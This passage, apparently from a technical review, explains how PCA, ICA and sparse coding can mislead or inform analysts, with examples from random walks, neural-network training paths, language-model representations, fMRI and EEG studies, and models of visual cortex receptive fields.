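6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first component has 61 percent, the first two have 76 percent and the first 12 have about 95 percent. The walk itself has no preferred direction. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched the predicted Lissajous curves very closely.

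They were interested in random walks because researchers were using PCA to plot how neural networks train. A network's parameters at one moment are a point in a space with one axis per parameter, and training moves that point along a path. Earlier work had found that two components accounted for most of the path's variance. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* recounts how another author found oscillations and Lissajous curves in such a plot and could not easily explain them.

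Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the training of a simple linear model and of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. Both training paths resembled a random walk with drift, a constant push in one direction. Training still makes progress despite this resemblance. However, two principal components can contain most of the variance in a path that is not close to lying in a plane.

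A random walk that is pulled towards a fixed point can look as undirected as a free one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made the pull proportional to the distance from the point. A walk that starts at the fixed point at first behaves like a free random walk, with the same 1/k² variances. Once it is far enough away for the pull to balance the random steps, it wanders over a sphere around the fixed point, and in the limit of infinitely many dimensions it never returns to that point.

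*The purposeful drunkard* describes a case in which PCA misled its author. The author and a colleague, Nina Panickssery, were studying a small network trained on modular addition, and ran a procedure that takes random steps through the network's possible parameters. All their other measurements suggested that the procedure was stable, but a plot of the top two components showed a smooth curve, so they concluded that it must be drifting in some hidden direction. The author later tried PCA on a pure random walk and saw much the same thing. The author had also seen arches in plots of activity across the layers of a network. Researchers had interpreted these as one behaviour that builds up with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers, but the first two components of a random walk would show the same patterns.

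### Turning points that mark real stages

An arch can still contain information. In the comments on the post, one researcher argued that when a process develops in stages, the first component tends to become a "developmental clock", and the second tends to turn at the midpoint of the development, which may be far from halfway through the recording. The researcher had seen this in a few systems but had only part of a proof.

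*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a case in which the bend could be checked. The experimenters trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next value from a few examples of a linear rule in their input. Two known methods do this well. Ridge regression works for linear rules in general, while a specialised solution works out which of the M rules used in training most likely produced the examples. The experimenters applied PCA to the outputs of many transformers at successive points in training.

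When M was neither very small nor very large, the path first bent towards ridge regression and then turned away to the specialised solution. Smoothness alone could have produced a bend, but the experimenters also measured, without using the components, how far each transformer's outputs were from those of the two known solutions. These distances confirmed that the transformers were close to ridge regression around the turning point and close to the specialised solution at the end. The experimenters had also left both solutions out of the PCA data, so the components could not have been fitted to them. The bend was real evidence because the experimenters could predict what lay at the turning point and measure the distance to it.

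### Circles and ripples in language models

PCA finds similar shapes inside language models. These models represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, so the names of the months are twelve points in a space with many dimensions. On a plot of the top two components, the months form a circle in calendar order. The years of history form an open curve, with ripples visible in further components.

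Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to the text on which the models are trained. They begin with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

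log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. In real text, the entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The part of the matrix for the months is therefore close to circulant, and its leading eigenvectors are a sine and a cosine. The years don't wrap round, so they give Lissajous curves with open ends.

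Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months or years falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. For the months, this predicts that the variance of the nth sine-cosine pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the distance over which the association fades, in units of half a year. If σ is large, the variances fall as 1/n², as they do in a random walk. The predicted shapes agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activity of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It explains why language models place celestial objects on a sphere, using spherical harmonics, which are the counterparts of sines and cosines on a spherical surface.

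The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than with others, and these associations were enough to restore the months' order. Associations with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it.

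This circle reflects a real cycle, unlike a phantom oscillation, because the calendar repeats. But its presence in a language model isn't evidence that the model uses it. A word-embedding model has the same circle and does no calculations with dates, which makes it a useful null model. Reading a year or a map position from a model's activity with a linear formula is also weak evidence of use, because the statistics of the text can account for the formula's success. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points that wrap round, such a formula works increasingly well as it includes more of the sine and cosine components.

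To show that a model uses the shape, researchers have to perturb its activity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged its activity for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance, and the averages lay along a twisted, rippled curve.

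Ripples like these are expected when many values are packed into a few dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the averages directly, nearby counts were similar, counts further apart were opposed, and counts further apart still were slightly similar again. They reproduced this pattern in two ways that had nothing to do with text. First, they took 150 artificial vectors arranged in a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and kept just the top five eigenvectors. Second, they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

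To test whether the model used the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the activity in the leading components. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then took a sentence with 42 characters on its last line and replaced the average activity for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activity was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

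These two experiments show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace, but not that the shape of the curve matters. The evidence for the shape comes from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Line widths lie on their own curve, and certain heads rotate the count and width curves into alignment, with a small offset. Such a head responds strongly when the count is slightly below the width, when the line is nearly full. The cosine similarity between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment. If the model stored the count along a single axis, there would be nothing to rotate, and multiplying the count by the width would give a number that kept growing as the line filled up.

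## Independent component analysis and the dispute over what it separates

Unlike PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) does not require its components to be at right angles to each other. It looks for components whose strengths are statistically independent, meaning that the strength of one gives no information about the strength of another. PCA only makes the strengths uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, two signals that are always large at the same moments, but with random signs, are uncorrelated but not independent.

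### The mixing model

ICA assumes that each sensor records a weighted sum of hidden signals, or sources. At each moment,

x = As

where x lists the recordings, with one entry per sensor, s lists the strengths of the sources, and A is the mixing matrix. Each column of A holds one source's weights, which stay the same throughout the recording. (In the earlier notation, X ≈ A × B, the weights were in B.) The analyst knows only x and has to estimate both A and s. Doubling a source and halving its weights leaves x unchanged, so analysts fix the variance of every source at 1.

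Most ICA algorithms start by whitening the data. They run PCA and divide each component's strengths by their standard deviation, which gives a list z of uncorrelated signals with a variance of 1. Suppose there are as many sources as sensors, and write z = Vs, where s is the list of sources. The sources are also uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so the covariance matrix of z is VVᵀ. Whitening makes this the identity matrix, so V can only rotate or reflect s. With ten sources, whitening leaves 45 unknown rotation angles.

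The components of z stay uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, under any rotation, so ICA uses the shape of their distributions to choose a rotation. A weighted sum of independent signals is usually closer to a Gaussian than the signals themselves, so the algorithm rotates z until its outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible.

One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is the average of y⁴ minus 3 for a signal y with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a spiky signal that stays near zero with occasional extreme values, and negative for a signal spread evenly over a range. If a candidate output mixes two independent sources at an angle θ,

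y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ

then its excess kurtosis is

k₁cos⁴θ + k₂sin⁴θ

where k₁ and k₂ are the excess kurtoses of the sources. If both are 3, the result is 3 at 0 degrees, 1.5 at 45 degrees and 3 again at 90 degrees. At the two peaks, y equals a single source.

If both sources are Gaussian, k₁ and k₂ are zero, and so is the result at every angle. No other measure would do better. The joint probability density of two independent Gaussian sources is

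(1/2π) exp[−(s₁² + s₂²)/2]

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so the rotated signals have exactly the same distribution as the sources. Their scatterplot is a round cloud, with no corners or arms to line up with the axes.

ICA can still separate the sources if only one is Gaussian. If that source is s₂, the excess kurtosis of y is k₁cos⁴θ, which is furthest from zero when y equals s₁, and s₂ is then the orthogonal component. The identifiability theorem for ICA covers the general case. If the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian and A is invertible, then unlimited data determine A up to the order, sign and scale of the sources. The theorem treats each time point as a separate sample. Methods that also use correlations between time points can separate Gaussian sources that fluctuate at different speeds.

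### Overlapping rectangles

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A scan usually has far more voxels than time points, so researchers normally use spatial ICA, which treats the voxels as samples and looks for components with independent maps. Temporal ICA looks for components with independent time courses instead. The two most popular algorithms have been FastICA, which maximises a measure such as kurtosis, and InfoMax, which in its standard form assumes spiky sources.

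In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) pointed out that there is no physical reason for the maps of different brain processes to be independent. They tested the two algorithms on artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. Each image contained one rectangle of active pixels, which had higher values on average than the background. The rectangle covered 15 percent of one image and 20 percent of the other.

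These two images are independent only if the rectangles overlap in exactly 3 percent of the image area. The second rectangle then covers a fifth of the first, just as it covers a fifth of the whole image. Rectangles that don't overlap are dependent, because a pixel in one can't be in the other. Daubechies and colleagues mixed the two images in fixed proportions and ran both algorithms on the mixtures.

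Both algorithms separated the independent rectangles when the active pixels varied widely. Halving the spread of the active pixels made both fail, leaving a trace of each rectangle in the other's map. Moving the rectangles apart made both succeed again at the smaller spread, although the images were no longer independent. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which learned the distributions from the data, separated the independent rectangles but did less well on the rectangles that didn't touch.

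The size of the rectangles mattered more than their overlap. When they covered 4 and 5 percent of the image, both FastICA and InfoMax worked at every overlap tested. With larger rectangles, FastICA did best at the overlap that made the components statistically independent, while InfoMax needed rectangles that hardly overlapped. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that the algorithms succeed because they find sparse components, in which only a few voxels are active. Others had already argued this for ICA of natural images.

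They also scanned three volunteers who watched two flickering checkerboard wedges, each covering a third of a disc. The wedges were independent within the disc when they overlapped by 40 degrees, but the algorithms did at best marginally better at that overlap than at others. The algorithms usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, so that each wedge activated a smaller share of the voxels.

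### The reply

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, traced the failures to the distributions of the sources. In ICA, a source is the whole image, including the background. For the medium and large rectangles, the active and background pixels together had a two-humped distribution with an excess kurtosis near zero. FastICA, as used in these tests, relied on kurtosis, and InfoMax assumed spiky sources with a single hump, so both were badly suited to these images.

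Their explanation also accounts for the effect of the spread. The two medium rectangles have excess kurtoses of about 0.8 and 0.6 at the wider spread. Halving the spread lowers these to about 0.26 and 0.09 without changing the overlap.

Calhoun and colleagues then generated independent sources with the same distributions and mixed them in random proportions. They added a very large rectangle that filled most of the image. They also added two algorithms, a version of InfoMax meant for flat distributions and a flexible one called ICA-EBM. The table gives the average separation error on a scale from 0 to 1, where they counted anything below 0.1 as good.

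| Rectangles | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax (spiky) | InfoMax (flat) | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

ICA-EBM separated all four pairs, so independence was enough to recover them whatever their sparsity. InfoMax and FastICA had failed on the medium rectangles because they assumed the wrong distributions. The very large rectangles are less persuasive as a counterexample to sparsity. They have the most active pixels but few background pixels, so the images are sparse if the active value is treated as zero. Calhoun and colleagues themselves observe that sparsity depends on that choice.

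The two groups also disagreed about an example in which both algorithms separated components that Daubechies and colleagues described as Gaussian. In each sample, one component had a large random value and the other had a value about ten times smaller. Daubechies and colleagues credited sparsity for the separation, because independence alone could not have separated Gaussian sources. Calhoun and colleagues replied that switching between large and small Gaussian values makes each source spiky, with an excess kurtosis above 3. They are right about this, and ICA should succeed on such sources.

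The reply doesn't refute all of the original argument. The new simulations used only independent sources, so they don't explain why both algorithms began to work when the medium rectangles were moved apart, even though the distribution of each source stayed the same. The reply also doesn't reanalyze the checkerboard scans, which fit both accounts because including more inactive voxels makes a map both sparser and spikier.

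The two accounts are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Daubechies and colleagues show that if the sources have a density proportional to exp(−α|u|), a standard spiky distribution, the best estimate penalises the sum of absolute values, as many sparse methods do. A clean map from InfoMax is therefore weak evidence that the brain's networks are independent of one another, since the map may be clean because it is spiky.

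### The number of components and the random start

Analysts have to decide how many components to extract, usually by keeping only the leading PCA components before running ICA. According to *Inferring task-related networks using independent component analysis in magnetoencephalography*, ICA may split one process into several if analysts extract too many components, and may merge several networks into one if they extract too few. In that study, a standard analysis found a single change in the theta rhythm of the frontal cortex, while ICA consistently divided it in two. The division may reflect two separate brain processes, or the analysts may have extracted too many components.

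*Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* treats the results at low and high numbers of components as levels of a hierarchy. This avoids choosing one number, but it doesn't show that any particular split of a component is real. A split is more convincing if the two parts respond differently to something the experimenter controls.

ICA can also merge patterns because they overlap. Daubechies and colleagues reanalysed scans of people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes. ICA of the original scans consistently returned one component that followed the picture blocks as a whole, and none that followed a single category. The researchers then joined the blocks for each category and ran ICA on each category separately, using only voxels in the cortical region under study. Using the resulting maps, they identified the category correctly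 89 percent of the time with InfoMax and 82 percent with FastICA. The original scans therefore contained information about the categories, and the single component was a poor guide to how many patterns were there.

The random start causes a different problem. ICA algorithms improve a first guess step by step, and they can stop at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. ICASSO, a common check, repeats the analysis many times from different starts, with resampled data, or both. It then groups the components from all the runs into clusters, using the absolute correlations between them so that a flipped sign doesn't matter. Each cluster gets a stability index:

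I = average similarity within the cluster − average similarity to other clusters

*Exploring Frequency-Dependent Brain Networks from Ongoing EEG Using Spatial ICA* explains that an index near 1 means almost every run found the component. According to *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI*, most researchers set the threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. Resampling the participants is a stricter test than changing the algorithm's starting point, because it also reveals components that depend on a few people.

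If every run finds every component once, each cluster has as many members as there were runs. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* used this as a measure of reliability. InfoMax's clusters were always the right size. FastICA produced 21 clusters of the wrong size in data from a sensory experiment and six in data from a motor task.

A repeatable ICA result can still be wrong. In the simulations by Calhoun and colleagues, standard InfoMax had an error of 0.92 on the large rectangles, with a spread of only 0.0005, so it failed about equally badly on every run. Averaging over many runs doesn't always give a stable result. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* reports running the whole ICASSO procedure four times for each frequency band to find which band best matched each network known from fMRI. The matches varied so much between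 repetitions that choosing a band seemed arbitrary. Sparse autoencoders also give different features from one training run to the next.

### Signal or noise

ICA returns a map and a time course for each component but no label, so someone has to decide which components come from brain activity and which from head movement, blood vessels or the scanner. In *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli*, the research team extracted 250 components from each person's scans. One of three researchers labelled each component "good", "maybe" or "artifact", and the team expected 70 to 90 percent to be artefacts. A second researcher checked 50 of the data sets, and the two discussed any differences. The team kept the components labelled "maybe" to avoid discarding brain activity.

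*Physiological Noise in Brainstem fMRI* calls manual sorting of components subjective and dependent on the sorter's experience. Some components have no correct label because they mix signal and noise, and *Hand classification of fMRI ICA noise components* warns that ICA may return many of these when the data are badly corrupted. Automated classifiers exist, but *Retinotopic coding organizes the interaction between internally and externally oriented brain networks* still used manual sorting because the classifiers performed poorly on its high-resolution scans.

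Experts can disagree about the same components, as they did in an exchange about temporal ICA. Breathing changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which alters blood flow and therefore the fMRI signal across the whole brain. Spatial ICA has difficulty isolating this global fluctuation because the fluctuation overlaps every other map. Glasser and colleagues therefore cleaned the data with spatial ICA, then applied temporal ICA, sorted the new components by hand and removed those they judged to be noise.

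Power disputed the labels of several components in a published critique. In their reply, *Classification of temporal ICA components for separating global noise from fMRI data* (2019), the method's developers accepted several of Power's comments but rejected the main criticisms. The components' independence could not settle the dispute, because a time course can be independent of the others whether it comes from the lungs or the cortex.

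Some components may reflect both artefact and arousal. *Time of day is associated with paradoxical reductions in global signal fluctuation* notes that some global components look like artefacts, while others may reflect arousal or whether the eyes are open. Drowsy people breathe differently, so a component that follows breathing may also follow arousal.

Measurements from outside the scan can help identify noise components. *Performance of Temporal and Spatial Independent Component Analysis* compares these components with separate records of breathing, heart rate, exhaled carbon dioxide and head movement. *Automating the Human Connectome Project's Temporal ICA Pipeline* describes software that chooses the number of spatial components and labels the temporal ones, tasks analysts previously did by hand. Automation makes the labels consistent, but a classifier trained on experts' labels would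 reproduce the experts' mistakes.

### Testing EEG components against the physics of the head

The best evidence that ICA can recover real sources comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Brain tissue and skull conduct electricity almost instantly, so each electrode records a weighted sum of signals from many places, as the model x = As assumes. When neurons in a small patch of cortex are active together, they produce voltages across the scalp that closely resemble those of a single dipole, a tiny current with one position and direction. ICA separates signals using only the independence of their time courses, not the positions of the electrodes. It does not optimise for scalp maps that match a dipole, so if its components have such maps, that is evidence that they correspond to real sources.

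Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, ran this test with 22 decomposition algorithms on 13 recordings of people doing a memory task. Each recording had 71 channels and about 300,000 time points. They found the best-fitting dipole for each component and counted the component as a match if the dipole left less than 10 percent of the variance in its scalp map unexplained.

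| Algorithm | Components that match a single dipole |
|---|---|
| AMICA | 48.6% |
| Extended InfoMax | 43.8% |
| InfoMax | 41.6% |
| FastICA | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 24.5% |
| PCA | 4.4% |

AMICA, the best of the ICA algorithms, learns the distribution of each source instead of assuming it. Only about three PCA components per recording matched a single dipole, and these were mainly large eye artefacts. PCA's scalp maps have to be at right angles to one another, which gives many of them a checkerboard pattern that no single dipole could produce. Maps from randomly chosen moments of the raw EEG matched a single dipole more often than PCA's did, but much less often than those from the best ICA algorithms.

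Delorme and colleagues also measured how much mutual information each algorithm removed, or how much less statistically dependent the component time courses were on one another than the original channels were. Across 18 algorithms, those that removed more mutual information also produced a larger share of components that looked like single sources, meaning that they matched a dipole under a stricter 5 percent limit (r² = 0.96).

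The relation between how much mutual information an algorithm removes and how many of its components match dipoles depends on which algorithms are included. The study left out sphering, a form of whitening that centres each component on one electrode. Such maps look like dipoles by construction, and 87 percent of them matched, so a dipole match is not enough by itself to show that an algorithm has separated sources. The study also left out three other algorithms because they removed less mutual information than sphering, and suggested that their default settings may have been unsuitable for so many channels. However, it kept PCA, which also removed less than sphering. Two of the three excluded algorithms had among the lowest independence scores, yet 27 and 40 percent of their components matched dipoles. Using the published figures for the 10 percent limit, r² is about 0.93 for the 18 algorithms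 included and about 0.02 when the three are restored.

The difference between PCA and the leading ICA algorithms doesn't depend on that correlation. But the percentages may not be typical, because Delorme and colleagues chose the participants partly by how well an earlier ICA had worked on their recordings. They picked seven good cases and seven poor ones, and later dropped a poor one. Even with AMICA, about half of the components did not fit a single-dipole model, and some of those that did came from the eyes or scalp muscles. Analysts can usually recognise eye and muscle components by their time courses, their frequencies and the position of the dipole.

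## Sparse coding in the visual cortex and sparsity as an analyst's choice

Daubechies and colleagues attributed ICA's success on brain scans to sparsity, which neuroscientists use in two ways. In the theory of sparse coding, it describes how the visual cortex represents each image with a few strongly active cells. In data analysis, it is a rule for choosing axes in recorded activity so that only a few components are active at a time. An analyst can look for sparse components even in a circuit whose neurons are active most of the time, and evidence that neurons fire sparsely doesn't show that sparse components are the right ones.

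### A sparse code for photographs

Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, each respond to a small part of the visual field. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that it responds to. In simple cells, a common type of V1 neuron, this pattern usually consists of a few parallel stripes with a particular orientation and width.

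Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such receptive fields would follow from describing natural images sparsely. They treated a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ:

I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The patterns are the same for every image, while the strengths aᵢ change from one image to the next. The algorithm chooses both to minimise

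E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second term penalises activity, where λ sets the weight of the penalty and σ sets the scale of the strengths. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S(x), with similar results. For a given sum of squared strengths, all three penalise activity less when it is concentrated in a few patterns. For example, if S is |x| and σ is 1, S adds up to 1 for strengths of (1, 0) and to 1.41 for strengths of (0.707, 0.707).

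Learning alternates between two steps. For each image, the algorithm keeps the patterns fixed and adjusts the strengths by

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until they settle. Here bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the image, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much patterns i and j overlap. Overlapping patterns therefore compete to explain the same part of the image, and the last term pushes the strengths towards zero. After a batch of images, the algorithm adjusts the patterns, adding to φᵢ a small multiple of the average of aᵢ times the reconstruction error. It also rescales each pattern to keep the variances of the strengths equal. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by enlarging the patterns and shrinking the strengths.

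Olshausen and Field first checked that the algorithm could recover the parts of artificial images built from a few pixels, gratings or small striped patches. They then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were localised, oriented and selective for stripe width. On average, their length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times for simple cells, and they responded to stripe widths spanning 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells.

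PCA of similar patches gave patterns that were not localised, and most did not resemble any known receptive field. It also gave identical-looking patterns for phase-scrambled images, which have the same amounts of coarse and fine detail but no edges, because scrambling the phases does not change the covariances between pixels that determine PCA's components.

Bell and Sejnowski reported in 1997 that ICA of natural scenes also produces edge filters. ICA and sparse coding make similar assumptions, so this result is not fully independent support for sparse coding. Olshausen and Field point out that their penalty can be read as the negative logarithm of a probability distribution. For log(1 + x²), this is the Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Adding the penalties amounts to assuming that the strengths are independent. ICA also assumes independence, and its InfoMax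 version assumes sources with sharply peaked, heavy-tailed distributions. *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons* likewise describes the two principles as having similar mathematical structures.

### Comparing the filters with real receptive fields

A model can produce some striped filters that resemble receptive fields without producing the same mixture of shapes as the visual cortex. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, measured that mixture in anaesthetised macaques. Ringach showed each neuron a rapid sequence of gratings and calculated its receptive field from the gratings that tended to precede its spikes. Eye movements of a thirtieth of a degree could have spoiled the measurements, so Ringach discarded about a third of the measurements as unstable, which left 70 simple cells.

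Ringach then fitted each receptive field with a Gabor function, a striped wave that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope:

A exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) cos(2πfx + φ)

The stripes have frequency f, and the envelope has width σₓ across them and σᵧ along them. The products σₓf and σᵧf describe the shape of the field regardless of its size, position or angle. Both are near zero for a round blob and large for a field with many long stripes.

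On this plot, the macaque cells spread out along a curve from blobs to fields with several stripes. Almost all the ICA filters lay close together and had more stripes than the cells. The sparse coding fields varied more, but the vast majority also had too many stripes. Neither model produced a significant number of the blob-like fields that are common in monkey V1. Sparse coding did better on symmetry, because its fields tended to have a light side and a dark side, like those of the sharply tuned cells.

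Ringach thought it premature to reject either theory, because the predicted shapes also depend on the choice of photographs, how they are prepared and the details of the algorithm. Later modellers showed that such details matter. Rehn and Sommer limited the number of active neurons instead of their total activity. A penalty of |x| is the same for five neurons with an activity of 0.2 as for one with an activity of 1, but a penalty on the number of active neurons is five times as large for the five. Their network predicted the diverse shapes of cortical receptive fields. Zylberberg and colleagues obtained the full range of shapes from a network of spiking neurons in which each synapse changed using only local information.

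*Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) changed a different assumption, that the patterns in an image add together. In a photograph, objects hide what is behind them. The paper compared a standard linear model with one that was identical except that its patterns could cover each other. Both models predicted many Gabor-like fields, but the one with occlusion predicted a much sparser code.

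These revisions show that sparse coding is compatible with Ringach's measurements. They are weaker evidence that the cortex uses it, because the modellers knew which distribution they had to match. A model that fits the shapes can also fail to match the neurons' orientation tuning. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* tested several forms of the sparsity penalty and found that all of them made most units sharply selective for orientation, whereas macaque neurons range fairly evenly from sharp to broad tuning.

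### Different objectives, similar filters

The larger difficulty is that many objectives produce oriented filters. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* describes three networks trained on a million patches of natural images: a linear network related to ICA, a sparse autoencoder without competition between its units, and a full sparse coding network. All three learned Gabor-like filters. With images from two eyes, maximising either kurtosis or information also gives filters similar to the receptive fields of binocular simple cells, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*.

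If two theories both predict oriented filters with near certainty, finding such filters in the cortex does not favour either one. The agreement probably comes more from the photographs than from any one objective. Olshausen and Field themselves write that their result "should not come as a surprise", since natural images contain localised, oriented structures.

Researchers can tell the theories apart only where their predictions differ, and the three networks did differ in how they responded to gratings. Full sparse coding gave the most selective responses, because units with overlapping filters suppress one another. Some monkey neurons appear more selective than a single layer of filters could be without such competition. This supports the idea that neurons in the cortex compete, although competition could serve purposes other than sparsity.

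Sparse coding can also be tested by changing what an animal sees. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, simulated six abnormal rearing conditions that experimenters had used to alter the development of V1. Three sparse coding models reproduced the observed changes in receptive fields in every condition. This is better evidence than a match with normal animals, because it tests whether the models predict how receptive fields depend on the input. But all three models fitted about equally well, so the experiments could not distinguish between them.

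### How much oriented filters help

Another way to test the theory is to measure what oriented filters achieve. If V1 has them because they remove redundancy from images, they should remove much more of it than other filters do. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured redundancy by the multi-information of the filter outputs y₁, y₂ and so on:

I(y) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) + … − H(y)

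H(yₖ) is the entropy of one output, and H(y) is the entropy of all of them together. The multi-information is zero if the outputs are independent.

Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage over methods that only remove correlations ranged from about 20 percent for grey images to more than 100 percent for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues found that ICA removed only about 3 percent more redundancy than filters that decorrelated the pixels but were otherwise random. They also found that ICA needed more bits than PCA to reconstruct an image to a given accuracy.

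They also fitted a two-parameter model in which the probability of a whitened image patch depends only on its distance from the origin. Rotating the filters makes no difference in this model, so oriented filters have no advantage. It still fitted the data significantly better than ICA, which assumes that the filters' outputs are independent. The outputs are dependent because a high-contrast patch tends to drive many filters strongly at once, and no rotation can remove this dependence.

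This is strong evidence against explaining orientation selectivity by redundancy reduction in a linear code, but less direct evidence against sparse coding, in which the strengths are not linear functions of the image and the patterns may outnumber the dimensions of the input. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, considered such a code as a possible strategy for V1, which has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. Eichhorn and colleagues also note that squared pixel error may be a poor measure of what an animal needs to see.

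### Measuring sparseness in the cortex

The most direct test of sparse coding is to measure how sparse cortical activity is. Barth and Poulet's *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* reviews recordings in which a minority of neurons produce most of the spikes. But activity can be sparse for many reasons, such as the need to save energy, even if the cortex has not optimised its code for sparseness.

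Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No Evidence for Active Sparsification in the Visual Cortex*, therefore looked at how sparseness changes. They used two measures, which *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* defines. Lifetime sparseness is high if a neuron responds to only a few stimuli, and population sparseness is high if a stimulus activates only a few neurons. A network that learns a sparse code should normally become sparser with experience. In the visual cortex of ferrets watching natural films, both measures fell as the animals gained visual experience. In rats, sparseness was higher under anaesthesia than when awake, although anaesthesia should weaken any active process that kept the code sparse. Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness.

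Berkes and colleagues report that most electrodes in the ferret recordings picked up the combined spikes of several neurons. This hides the sparseness of each neuron, and if the number of neurons each electrode detected changed with age, that could look like a change in the code.

Zylberberg and DeWeese replied with simulations of sparse coding networks that regulate their own firing rates. If the neurons fire too rarely at first, they become more active as the network learns, so sparseness falls even as the receptive fields come to resemble those of adult V1. The ferret result therefore doesn't rule out sparse coding, although it removes a prediction that would have supported it. The anaesthesia result needs a different explanation, because anaesthesia doesn't involve learning. Experience can also increase sparseness. In another experiment, several days of passive exposure to a set of images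 made V1 responses sparser, mainly because weakly and moderately active neurons responded less.

### Sparse component analysis

None of this affects the use of sparsity to choose axes. Zimnik and colleagues (*Neuron*, 2026) developed sparse component analysis (SCA) for recordings in which individual neurons take part in several processes. They reasoned that if an animal can combine separate computations flexibly, those computations will not always be active together, so components that each follow one computation will be sparser in time than components that mix them.

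SCA calculates the strengths as XU and rebuilds the data as XUV, so XU and V correspond to A and B in the earlier notation. Leaving out constant offsets, it minimises

‖W(X − XUV)‖² + λₛ‖XU‖₁ + λₒ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. W gives more weight to moments when overall activity is low, so that the strong activity during a movement doesn't dominate the fit at the expense of the weaker activity before it. The second term adds up the absolute values of the strengths, and the third pushes the components' weights towards right angles with each other. Each row of V must have length 1, which prevents SCA from lowering the sparsity penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the weights. Unlike sparse coding models of V1, SCA normally uses fewer components than there are neurons.

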